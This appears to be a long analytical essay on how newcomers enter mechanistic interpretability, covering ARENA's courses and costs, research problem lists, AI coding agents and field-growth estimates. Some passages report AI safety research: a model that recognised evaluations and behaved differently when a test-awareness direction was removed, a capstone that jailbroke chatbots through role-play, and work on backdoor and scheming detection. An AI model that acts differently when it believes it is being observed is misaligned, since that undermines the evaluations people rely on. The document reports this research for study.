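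The interpretability section shrank from eight days to five while the number of topics grew. In autumn 2025 some students said interpretability deserved two weeks, and in 2026 some reported that they and others had got through only about half the material. A student who keeps up should be able to write a small transformer, read and change its internal values, and reproduce a known result. That is enough to start on one of the easier problems on Nanda's list. Students get much less practice at choosing a problem and judging their own evidence, because the capstone lasts only a week.

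### Studying outside the course

The exercises are free online, and ARENA runs a Slack group for people who study them alone. By the time of the report on the second course, the group had over 300 members and the website had received more than 2,800 unique visitors. Later impact reports do not update these 2023 figures, and nobody has published a count of how many people finished the exercises. Even if only one in 20 of those visitors had worked through them, that would be about 140 people, close to the 154 who took part in London from the third course to the eighth.

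Other programs use the material too. ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, asked for parts of it in 2023. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, a list of events, includes CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in New York in July 2026 that follows ARENA's curriculum. By mid-2025 ARENA thought it could do more good by supporting these programs and people studying alone than by making small improvements to its own course. In 2026 it moved the exercises to a new website, where it hopes to add accounts and progress tracking, which could also show how many people finish.

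Studying alone takes discipline, and one participant in 2025 had been losing momentum after a week of doing the exercises at home. Another, in 2026, said the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than faster learning.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

From the fifth course onwards, ARENA surveyed participants before the first day and again on the last, asking them to rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

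| Course | Participants | Interpretability, before and after | Finding circuits, before and after | Confirmed full-time AI safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, May–June 2023 | At least 16 | Not measured | Not measured | 1 |
| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | Only after | Not given separately | 4 |
| 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 8, most held before the course |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4 |
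| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.2 to 8.7 | None reported |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 4.3 to 7.9 | 6, all held before the course |

The third course is missing because ARENA does not seem to have published an impact report on it. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) announced the course for January 2024 in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*. The course had 11 participants.

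Sixteen people answered the 2023 exit survey. Fourteen strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, but only five strongly agreed that they were now more confident of being a good fit for the field. Some had become more interested in AI governance, which surprised the organisers. One participant joined a team at OpenAI that evaluates dangerous capabilities, and another reached the final interviews for a job at DeepMind.

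ARENA asked its 33 autumn 2024 participants how confident they were about three interpretability tasks. The average was 5.6 out of 7, but nobody had answered the same question at the start, so there is no baseline. Four people had full-time safety jobs lined up, and 24 were applying or planning to apply. Two were less sure than before that AI safety was right for them. ARENA reasonably counted that as useful, since it is better to discover those doubts during a five-week course than after starting a job.

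In spring 2025, eight of the 28 participants were already alignment researchers. ARENA explained that most of those with jobs or doctoral places at the end of the course already had them at the start and had come to prepare for them. This also makes the four jobs from 2024 less impressive. A reader had asked how four people could complete a hiring process in about four weeks, and some had probably started earlier.

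When the autumn 2025 course ended, four of its 27 participants had confirmed jobs. ARENA said the course had also led at least two others to enter hiring processes and one to find a part-time role. It reported that four of the 29 participants in early 2026 were in hiring processes, one of them because of ARENA.

The summer 2026 course had the most applicants, at 571, and the most academically senior participants, with 12 of the 26 holding or studying for a doctorate. Eight already worked in AI safety or had come from another fellowship. ARENA wrote that six people had jobs and another six were in hiring processes. Two of those hiring processes had come about through the course, and ARENA called them "counterfactual placements", although a hiring process may not lead to a job.

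None of the reports gives the number of people who went into interpretability, so the evidence is indirect. Across the four courses from 2025 and 2026, 40 of 110 participants named interpretability as their favourite part. Three of the four capstones that O'Rourke and McDougall singled out in 2023 studied what happens inside a model. One looked for the part of a maze-solving network that made it pursue the wrong goal, another traced how information moves through a language model during long prompts, and the third looked for "truth directions" in GPT-2 XL. The fourth got chatbots to produce harmful text by having them play a character. But the OpenAI hire went into evaluations, and the employers ARENA mentions most often, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, do a great deal of evaluation work. The course probably brought a sizeable minority of its students into interpretability.

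### What the surveys cannot show

Self-rated gains in interpretability are similar from course to course, between 2.4 and 3.3 points, which suggests that the week has a real effect, though it is less clear what that effect is. Taken literally, an average rating of 7 out of 10 would put people well on the way to complete expertise after five days of teaching, so the ratings probably measure confidence more than skill. After three courses in a row, ARENA wrote that the week had turned "beginners into competent practitioners" who could contribute to research, a much stronger claim than self-ratings can support.

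Participants may also use the rating scale differently as they learn. Some in autumn 2025 said that when they rated themselves at the start, they had not known how much they were missing. If so, their starting scores were too high and the gains are understated. ARENA later asked participants to judge their first ratings in hindsight. In early 2026, about equal numbers thought they had overrated, underrated and correctly rated themselves. In the summer, most thought they had been about right, and more of the rest thought they had underrated themselves than overrated themselves. These answers give no consistent reason to adjust the scores in either direction.

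The specific questions are better than the general ones because people have a clearer idea of whether they can build a one-layer transformer than of whether they are good at interpretability. In summer 2026, confidence in building one rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of 26 participants gave themselves the top score. But they had just done this exercise with a partner and a teaching assistant nearby. A better test would be to have students explain a behaviour of an unfamiliar model before and after the course. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-reports, including common standards for judging capstones, but the published results still consist almost entirely of surveys.

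Participants also estimated how long the course content would have taken them to learn alone. The averages for the whole course range from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. The estimate for interpretability was between 3.1 and 3.7 weeks until summer 2026, when it fell to 2.4. ARENA gives no reason for the drop, but better AI tutors or a more academic group of students could explain it. All of these estimates are hypothetical, and they assume that participants would have kept going on their own.

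Satisfaction is even less informative. Overall enjoyment averaged between 8.8 and 9.7 out of 10 in the five courses from 2024 on. People can enjoy five weeks of free housing, interesting company and good teaching without becoming researchers, though a course they hated would be unlikely to teach them much. The early 2026 course scored highest but ended with no confirmed full-time jobs for its participants.

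Participants' plans to apply for safety jobs are weak evidence of the course's effect, because ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety, and many would have reported the same plans before they arrived. Their average confidence that the field was right for them rose every time, by between 0.4 and 1.3 points, but it was already 7.4 or higher at the start. In 2023 the organisers planned to contact participants after about six months to ask where they were working and whether the course had helped. Later impact reports contain no such follow-up, although it would be more informative than another end-of-course survey. To measure the course's effect, ARENA would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. It selected 35 of 571 applicants in summer 2026, so there should be enough of these applicants to form one.

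### Joseph Bloom's capstone and career

Joseph Bloom, who had studied computational biology and statistics, took the first ARENA course and did the capstone on decision transformers, which predict actions that would earn a reward the user specifies. Bloom wanted to know whether circuit analysis was possible on a model that acts as if it has goals.

The setting was a small grid with a green goal square and obstacles that moved at random. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, while hitting a wall or an obstacle gave a reward of −1 and ended the game. Bloom first trained an ordinary agent with code from the ARENA exercises, then trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads on records of that agent's games. When given a target reward of 0.9, the transformer went to the goal. With a target of 0, it avoided both the goal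 and the obstacles. With a target of −1, it still stayed away from the goal but no longer avoided obstacles.

Bloom left out the usual rescaling steps so that the scores for the three actions would be a plain sum of contributions from the model's parts. One part reads the grid directly. For the square straight ahead, its push towards moving forward instead of turning right is about

0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

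The codes are the numbers the game uses for objects and colours. A wall has object code 2 and colour code 5, which gives −3.17, a strong push to turn. The goal has codes 8 and 1, which gives +1.42. An obstacle has codes 6 and 2, which gives only +0.14, so this part does almost nothing to avoid obstacles.

Something else therefore had to do that job. When Bloom replaced the output of one attention head with its average, the model started walking into obstacles even when its target was 0.9. When he did the same to the other head, the model entered the goal from above when its target was −1. This suggests that the two heads had partly separate functions.

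Early versions of the model learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the goal too, because obstacles were coded as 6 and the goal as 8, which made the input for an obstacle three-quarters of the input for the goal. Bloom worked around this by training the model on more examples of the last step of each game, and said that a separate input for each kind of object would have been better. Bloom did not consider the analysis rigorous and described it as "proof of concept (and practice!)".

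The work continued after the course with the four-month grid-puzzle project. By the second ARENA course, Bloom was helping to mentor the maze capstone and spoke one-to-one with most participants about their projects and independent research. Bloom later went through MATS and co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Bloom now runs the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, which works on auditing and monitoring AI systems and on detecting scheming.

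ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists eight publications, including a 2025 paper on a fault in sparse autoencoders called absorption. A feature that seems to mean "this word starts with S" may fail to respond to certain words that do, because a more specific feature responds instead. Someone who trusts the first feature's label, as beginners do, would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the letter. Bloom is a good example of a student who went on to improve the tools.

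It is less clear how much ARENA contributed to this career. The course supplied working code, a deadline and a reason to start, and McDougall gave feedback. But the idea came from Paul Colognese, and Bloom did much of the later work independently. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* lists the founding of Decode Research among the results of a MATS cohort, so two programs can claim credit for the same career. Bloom is also one of ARENA's most successful graduates, and the average graduate has probably gained much less.

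### What it costs

After ARENA published its 2024 results, a reader complained that nobody could judge whether the course was good value without knowing its cost. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find out that AI safety is not for you, compared with a weekend hackathon.

ARENA replied that it was "among the most cost-effective technical AI safety training programmes" because it selected strong people, paid no stipends, and taught far more than a hackathon could. It also pointed to the four people with jobs and the 24 who were applying or planning to apply. These points are sensible, but the reply gave no cost figures. A second reader found a grant of £245,895 on Open Philanthropy's website and asked whether that was the cost.

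Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, first funded ARENA with $18,800 in February 2023. For the second course, it recommended $223,569 for the company Conjecture, which was to host it, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) records another $146,165 for a nonprofit of that name. Open Philanthropy added £100,000 in November 2023 and another grant in July 2024. In January 2025 it made a much larger grant, which it first announced as £817,200, or about $1 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) gives the final amount as £845,790. The grants total about $1.87 million.

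Dividing each grant by the number of people on the courses it probably paid for gives the following:

| Grant | Amount | Courses | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, two grants | $369,734 | 2.0 | At least 16 | At most $23,100 |
| November 2023 | $127,350 | 3.0 | 11 | $11,600 |
| July 2024 | $318,272 | 4.0 | 33 | $9,600 |
| January 2025 | $1,037,061 | 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 | 84 | $12,300 |

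These figures assume that ARENA had no other funding and spent each grant entirely on the courses listed beside it. The last row includes the early 2026 course because ARENA described it as part of its "2025 grant period". If the money also covered the summer 2026 course, the figure falls to about $9,400. Some of the grant money must have paid for exercises that anyone can use, so teaching the participants in London cost less than the table suggests, but the table also leaves out the wages they gave up. O'Rourke and McDougall called the second course "quite expensive to run" and expected cheaper office space to help, which fits the fall in cost after 2023.

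A cost of $12,300 per participant is not much by the field's standards. In 2026, MATS offers each participant a stipend and computing worth $13,000 a month, before housing. If saving time were ARENA's only benefit, the three courses funded by the 2025 grant would have saved each participant nearly six weeks of study, at a cost of about $2,100 per week saved. That is expensive for a student but less than many software engineers earn in a week.

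The more important figure is the cost of each additional researcher. That cost is about $37,000 if one participant in three goes into AI safety because of the course, and about $123,000 if one in ten does. In both cases, the cost of each additional interpretability researcher is higher. Either estimate might be a cost worth paying, but ARENA has not published the follow-up data needed to tell which is more accurate.

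## How problem lists changed, 2024 to 2026

People who finish ARENA's exercises need a research problem to work on. By mid-2024 the obvious source, Nanda's list of 200 problems, was over a year and a half old. That summer the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list. The team wrote that earlier lists such as Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field", but that many of their ideas no longer reflected what researchers saw as the frontier.

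### Apollo Research's list, 2024

While deciding what to work on next, the team had more ideas than it could carry out, and its list was made up of the surplus. Nanda had instead picked problems for newcomers. The team's list has no difficulty grades or time estimates, and the team warned that some ideas were vague. But each idea is labeled with the first name of whoever proposed it, and the team invited readers to get in touch.

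| Category | Ideas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary learning | 23 | Do the features for maths and physics split in the same way when the dictionary grows? |
| Applied interpretability | 9 | Can sparse autoencoders reveal a backdoor in a small model without the inputs that trigger it? |
| Theory | 6 | How rarely should a language model's features be active? |
| Models that are easier to interpret | 3 | Can one convert a trained model into a more readable form without making it much worse? |
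| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 | What is a feature? |
| Other ways to find features | 1 | What happens if one searches directly for directions that are easy to describe? |
| Engineering | 1 | Make a better set of simple stories for training small models. |

Half of the 46 ideas on Apollo's list are about sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders and was missing from the 2022 list. The family also includes transcoders, which use a dictionary of features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The indirect-object and greater-than tasks still appear, but as tests for transcoders. The list has nothing on reinforcement learning, small transformers that learn to sort or add, or how circuits form during training. The team was planning its own work, so these gaps mostly reflect its interests and aren't a verdict on the missing subjects.

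One idea on the list looks ideal for a beginner. A sparse autoencoder's feature strengths cannot be negative, so each feature covers only one side of a direction. If a model uses both sides, the dictionary needs two entries that point in opposite directions. Do sparse autoencoders learn such pairs in language models? With all entries scaled to length one, the beginner computes

d_i · d_j

for every pair of entries and looks for values near −1. This takes a few lines of code and a dictionary that someone else has already trained.

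A commenter on the post largely answered the question. In an autoencoder with about 256,000 features, trained on GPT-4, only 286 features (roughly 0.1%) had a partner with a value below −0.9, and 1,314 (roughly 0.5%) had one below −0.7. The result comes from a single autoencoder, and the commenter did not examine what the few pairs meant. Still, anyone planning to spend a week on the question would have found most of the work already done by someone with better access.

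Lee Sharkey proposed a project that sounds just as simple and is much harder, which is to explain how a small transformer predicts the second token of a text from the first. Many models receive a fixed marker before the text begins. No position can read later ones, so everything the model computes at the marker is the same for every text. At the first real token t, an attention head can attend only to the marker and to t itself. Its output is

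a(t) · v(t) + (1 − a(t)) · v₀

where a(t) is the attention weight on the token, v(t) is what the head copies from it, and v₀ is the constant that the head copies from the marker. Every internal value at this position depends on t alone, so a researcher can run the model on its whole vocabulary and miss nothing. Sharkey argued that if researchers cannot reverse-engineer this case, they have little hope with longer texts.

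It is hard to know when to stop. A table of the model's predictions for every first token would be accurate but explain nothing, so the beginner has to decide how much shorter than the table a good explanation must be. Experienced researchers don't agree on that.

A MATS mentor also revived an old beginner's problem in the comments. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, and it is unclear whether the narrow ones are real or a product of the method. The mentor suggested studying this in a small transformer that finds the maximum of a list. A dictionary with one entry per possible number should learn roughly one feature for each maximum, and a larger one should split them in ways the researcher can predict, for example by the second-largest number. How a transformer finds a maximum is not important in itself, but researchers already understand this model, so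 they can use it to test a method they don't understand.

### A review by 29 authors, 2025

Sharkey and colleagues released their review of open problems in January 2025 and a journal version in September. Apollo Research compiled it for the funder Schmidt Sciences from the views of 29 authors at companies, universities and nonprofits. One of them, Joseph Bloom, had been an ARENA student two years earlier.

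The review has three main parts. The part on methods distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components, describe what each one does, then test the descriptions. In concept-based work, they start with a concept, such as truth, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it, often with a probe. The part on applications covers monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, controlling them, predicting their behaviour in new situations, and learning science from models that have learned patterns people missed. The last part covers policy and philosophy.

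The section on methods also helps explain why the 2022 list became dated. Many of Nanda's problems involved working out what a particular neuron or attention head does. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into such units. Individual heads, like neurons, often do several unrelated jobs, and some representations may span several layers.

Few of the review's problems suit a beginner working alone. For example, one problem is that current methods of splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations. It comes with no model, dataset or test, and a research group could work on it for years without agreeing on what would count as a solution. Monitoring a deployed system in real time is a more definite problem, but it is better suited to a company that has such a system.

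A newcomer can draw a smaller question from the review. For example, Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect only correlations. A newcomer could take a published probe for true statements and, as in ARENA's exercises, steer a small model along its direction, with a random direction as the control. That might take a week. But the newcomer must first choose a concept, a model, an intervention and a control, and beginners find those choices hardest. The review is more useful as an overview of the field. Nanda, a co-author, recommends it to newcomers for that purpose but warns them not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers with differing views wrote the separate sections.

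### From a menu to a process

In September 2025 Nanda published new advice for beginners. In 2022 he had offered them a long menu of problems, and now he mainly described an order in which to work:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics. Write a small transformer, learn activation patching and probes, and use a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about whether they are original.
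3. Work in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, drop the project unless it is going very well. The best ones grow into full projects.

The order depends on how soon people discover a mistake, which may take hours for a faulty experiment and months for a poor choice of problem. Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise the skills with quick feedback first and to "cheat" on the slow ones, by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. He also advises them to spend at least an hour after each small project working out what went wrong.

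He still suggests starter projects, but only seven, down from hundreds. One is to replicate the finding that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses requests, then try the method on another model or concept. In another, the beginner tries as many methods as possible to find a secret word that researchers have trained models to conceal.

Nanda also names three kinds of work that he now considers past fads: toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, circuits made of heads and layers, and small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He thinks researchers have already learned the main lesson from toy models, that some of them are interpretable, and he doubts that further details will carry over to real models. With circuits, people found the important components but then had no obvious next step. These objections are to the work as research. Explaining how a tiny transformer finds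 a maximum is still as good an exercise as it was in 2022, and Nanda says novelty does not matter in throwaway projects.

A process should go out of date more slowly than a list of problems, because people can follow the same steps with new methods. It is also harder to use, because the reader must find a question, notice when it is unproductive and choose another. Nanda's experience comes largely from mentoring people he had selected, some of whom could ask him for help when they were stuck. Someone working alone may struggle to apply the rule "drop it unless it is going very well" without knowing what going well looks like.

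### Nanda's turn to practical tasks

The new advice fits the change of direction Nanda had already made in his MATS stream. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that his Google DeepMind team had also given up complete reverse engineering to work on particular safety problems. The team had found ambitious work disappointing, including its own work on sparse autoencoders. Most existing methods also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models, long written reasoning and agents acting in complex environments.

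The team now tries to tie each project to a proxy task, a test of whether the researchers are getting closer to their real goal. It starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning or training a probe, as Nanda also advises MATS applicants to do. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

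Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations and reran the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the case to argue that simple steering can do more than elaborate methods.

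Organising research this way has drawn reasonable objections. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, warns that a proxy task tracks the real goal less closely as people get better at the task. Other critics doubt that anyone can predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful, and fear that planning research around expected uses discourages curiosity. Nanda's approach leaves room for curiosity, but he wants researchers to limit their exploration time and then test their findings on a practical task.

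Finding a model's secret word gives beginners a problem with a checkable answer, which they have lacked since the algorithmic problems went out of fashion. A person without a mentor can tell whether a method has found the word, but would have trouble judging whether a circuit diagram is complete. One drawback is that the simplest method may be the best, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. A project that Nanda supervised on apparent self-preservation in AI models succeeded by changing prompts and studying the results, without using the models' internals. The project was good for safety research, but it was poor practice in mechanistic interpretability.

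### The lists of 2025

Nanda kept writing lists. His February 2025 list for MATS applicants opened with reasoning models, and he noted that some had only 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small, and seemed practical to study. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, applicants to his August 2025 call could choose a problem for the research task from a long list of suggestions. The list had become part of a selection test, and at least one experienced person would look at the answers.

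Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a list of research areas alongside the December announcement. It includes explaining why a model misbehaved in a particular case, building monitors from probes that need little compute, comparing a model before and after training, and using AI agents to do interpretability research. The areas are broad, with few ready-made problems, though the team suggests the secret-word models for others to practise on.

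The team considers reasoning models especially neglected. Suppose a model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a maths problem, writes "Wait", tries another approach for 40 sentences, and checks the answer. Activation patching examines the computation behind one token, but it is unclear which token to choose. The last token probably copies an earlier answer, and the hard part may have been detecting the mistake or finding the second approach. A model with 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps for one token, and about 100,000 over a thousand tokens.

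One method the team likes is to measure how much each sentence matters. The researcher cuts the reasoning off just before sentence i, lets the model finish it 100 times, and counts the correct answers. Then they do the same just after the sentence. The importance of the sentence is

P(correct | sentences 1 to i) − P(correct | sentences 1 to i − 1)

Anyone who can run the model can try this, but it takes far more compute than patching GPT-2 small. A solution of 100 sentences can be cut at 101 places, so running the model 100 times from each cut produces 10,100 continuations, and each may be long. If the model succeeds about half the time, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a sentence has to change the success rate by about 14 points before the effect can be distinguished from chance. With 100 sentences, a few will seem to meet that threshold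 by luck.

### What AI coding agents changed

In 2022 beginners spent much of their time writing and debugging code, and AI can now do most of that work. In September 2025 Nanda advised using AI heavily but with some limits. He said beginners should write the ARENA exercises themselves and use a chatbot only as a tutor. For research, he preferred an editor in which people read the AI's code as it appears, and thought more independent agents such as Claude Code were tempting but bad for learning. He also said researchers should rewrite by hand any important experiment that an AI mostly wrote before publishing it.

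BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gives beginners bolder advice in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*. It tells people with 30 hours for a project to let AI write all the code. It argues that they don't have time to learn both engineering and research, and should spend the hours learning which experiments to run and how to revise their ideas when a result surprises them. It advises them to check that the code does what they intended by asking the same model to summarise it, then asking more questions until they are confident.

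BlueDot is right about the time, but its check is weak. If an AI patches the wrong token position, the graphs may look normal, and its summary may describe the intended experiment rather than the one it ran. A beginner who has patched a model by hand knows stronger tests. Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing, and replacing every activation in a layer with those from another run should reproduce that run's output. Similarly, in ordinary software work at leading AI companies, inexperienced programmers often accept AI code uncritically, while senior engineers notice and correct bad design, according to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*.

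The small jobs that supervisors used to give students may also be disappearing. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to ask a student to run a quick test to see whether a question was worth pursuing. Now he can do that with Claude Code and a few days of computing. This is one person's experience and isn't specific to interpretability. But such a test is very close to what Nanda calls a mini-project, and a student who ran one also received the supervisor's feedback.

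Selection tests have started to reflect these changes. For its winter 2027 program, MATS gave applicants in experimental research one or two assessments of "research taste and technical implementation skills". *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) describes the tests from the previous round. Applicants had an AI assistant for the coding test, which was mostly about writing good evaluations of a language model's output. In the other test, they read about a fictional situation involving AI, proposed explanations, and decided which follow-up experiments to run first. The applicant did poorly on the coding test, scoring 435 out of 600, but still got a place.

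About 394 applicants took an earlier version of the research taste test for summer 2026, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. The grades included "Cheated", for applicants who had misused AI tools. Mentors want participants who work well with AI, but the test can't measure an applicant's judgment if the AI supplies it. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recommends moving the program from teaching towards research sprints. It also suggests a week of work on open-source software, partly because people who code with AI may never learn to recognise good code.

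### What makes a good first problem

Few problems suit a newcomer, because a good one must be bounded, need little compute, have an answer the newcomer can check, and produce a result somebody would care about.

| Problem | Bounded | Cheap | Checkable | Of interest if solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does a tiny transformer find the larger of two numbers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Do sparse autoencoders learn opposite pairs? | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little, until someone answers it |
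| How does a small model predict the second token from the first? | Only if one fixes a standard | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| What secret word is a model hiding? | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Yes, if the method works elsewhere |
| Which sentences matter in a model's reasoning? | For one solution | No | Partly | Yes |
| What is the right way to split up a network? | No | Depends | No | Very much |

Checkability and interest conflict most often. A beginner can easily check an answer that is already known to whoever designed the task or planted the secret, but that answer isn't new, so the interest has to come from the method. A technique that finds a planted word may fail on something a model learned to hide during ordinary training, and testing this is a longer and less certain project.

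The more precisely someone states a problem, the more easily a better-equipped researcher can answer it in an afternoon, or an AI agent can do the whole thing. A precise problem also leaves a beginner with fewer decisions to practise on. A vague problem offers plenty, but a beginner without a mentor will find it hard to tell good decisions from bad ones.

For the first few weeks, someone working alone should put being able to check their results ahead of how interesting the problem is, because those checks can replace some of a mentor's feedback. A sensible compromise is a project BlueDot Impact recommends to software engineers, which is to reproduce one finding from a paper and then make one small change. This should take about 20 hours if the code is published. Comparing the reproduction with the original result shows whether the setup works, and the change leads to a question whose answer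 isn't in the paper. Since an AI agent can now do much of the reproduction, the beginner learns most from choosing the change and predicting its effect before running it.

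## How much of the field's growth the programs and lists caused

Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly while newcomers were using these programs and lists. ChatGPT's release, a hiring boom at AI companies and thousands of papers on language models came in the same years. Estimating how much of the growth the programs and lists caused requires knowing how much the field grew and what their participants would have done without them.

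### How much the field grew

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability that April, including 17 at Anthropic, which had hired ten people in 2023. The estimate covers paid jobs devoted to the subject, so it leaves out most PhD students, MATS participants and people who do some interpretability alongside other work. In a 2025 interview with Nanda on 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin spoke of "hundreds of people" contributing to a field that had been quite small four years earlier. His figure was a loose one for everyone who contributes, so comparing it with the 2024 estimate does not show how much the field grew.

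*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of staff at each AI safety organisation it lists. The ten it classes under interpretability have an estimated 122 full-time staff in total, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at the start-up Goodfire. Each organisation has only one category, so the total includes everyone at Goodfire but nobody from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A commenter pointed out that the list also misses many academics because they don't work at self-described AI safety organisations. With DeepMind and more university groups added, "hundreds" is believable for 2025.

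Counts of papers cover more years:

- Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers with the topic label "mechanistic interpretability" at five large AI conferences.
- *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a search for the phrase in Scopus, a database of academic publications.
- *A genealogy of AI safety* counts preprints on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing.
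- Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, give the number of submissions to the field's main workshop, which they helped to run.

| Count | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 34 | 69 | – | – | – | 657 | – |
| Publications in Scopus | – | – | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |
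| Papers at five conferences | – | – | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| Workshop submissions | – | – | – | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |

The levels differ so much partly because a paper on probing doesn't have to use the words "mechanistic interpretability". The number of conference papers with the label rose almost eightfold from 2023 to 2025, but the conferences also grew, from 12,121 accepted papers to 19,800. The label's share of all accepted papers rose a little under fivefold, from about 0.11% to 0.51%.

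Some of that rise reflects changes in where people published and what they called their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most researchers in this community shared their results on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would help make AI more capable. The early counts therefore miss a good deal of research. Academics later began to use the label "mechanistic interpretability" for the kind of work they had already been doing. The preprint count depends less on the label and is probably the best guide of the four. It rose about 9.5-fold in four years.

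The workshop's submission counts also need correcting, because some of the growth may come from AI-written papers. Single-author papers made up 9% of submissions in 2024 and 24% in 2026, and Arditi and colleagues found that they were more likely than average to read as AI-written. Without any single-author papers, submissions still rose from about 130 to about 610 over that period. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report more than 600 attendees in 2025, although attending a workshop takes much less commitment than doing research.

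### How many people came through the routes

Author lists give a rough idea of who passed through the programs. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, and at least three of them (about 10%) had ties to the programs. Joseph Bloom attended ARENA and MATS, Arthur Conmy was a MATS participant whose work on ACDC had support from REMIX, and Joseph Miller gave MATS as an affiliation. The share may well be higher, because author lists give people's employers and not the courses they took.

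Adding up the programs' own totals would count some people more than once. Of these three people, ARENA could count one as a success, REMIX one and MATS all three, for a total of five. Similar overlaps appear in MATS's alumni survey, where one respondent had since gone to ARENA and another was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp.

At least 13 people at Anthropic were credited on items in the April 2024 update. One was Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the MATS paper on sparse autoencoders, so the program supplied at least one member of the largest team in the field. Nanda counted seven of his alumni at frontier AI companies in 2025. Even if all seven had been at Anthropic, they would have been less than a fifth of its 40 interpretability staff. Including alumni of other MATS streams and of ARENA would raise that share, but these figures are not evidence that the programs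 supplied most of the company's team.

Alumni are more prominent among the people who organise the field. Two of the three people who analysed the workshop's submissions, Andy Arditi and Iván Arcuschin, had been lead authors on projects in Nanda's MATS stream. All three were also program chairs, so they had a say in what the workshop accepted.

Published papers allow a more systematic check. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three major conferences between 2019 and 2026. It found 2,328 on AI safety, of which 657 were on interpretability (the match with the preprint count is a coincidence). It then searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgments to identify the organisation that led each one, if that organisation was on a list of safety organisations. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal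 institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

Not all of MATS's 48 papers were on interpretability. Even if they had been, they would be only 7% of the 657 papers, or about 8% after allowing for the tenth of affiliations that the search probably missed. These figures exclude what alumni published after they moved to a company or university, as well as workshop papers and forum posts, which are common first publications for newcomers. Still, MATS can have directly produced only a small share of the field's conference papers.

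### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of about 157 alumni (46%) answered. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. MATS reports that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

The 78% is most likely a share of the roughly 49 respondents who had published. It cannot be a share of all 72, because only 68% had a publication. About 38 respondents, or 53% of the 72, would then have had a publication that they thought might depend on MATS.

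The other 85 alumni did not answer. If none of them had such a publication, the share among all alumni is

0.46 × 0.53 ≈ 24%

If every one of them had one, it is

0.46 × 0.53 + 0.54 × 1 ≈ 78%

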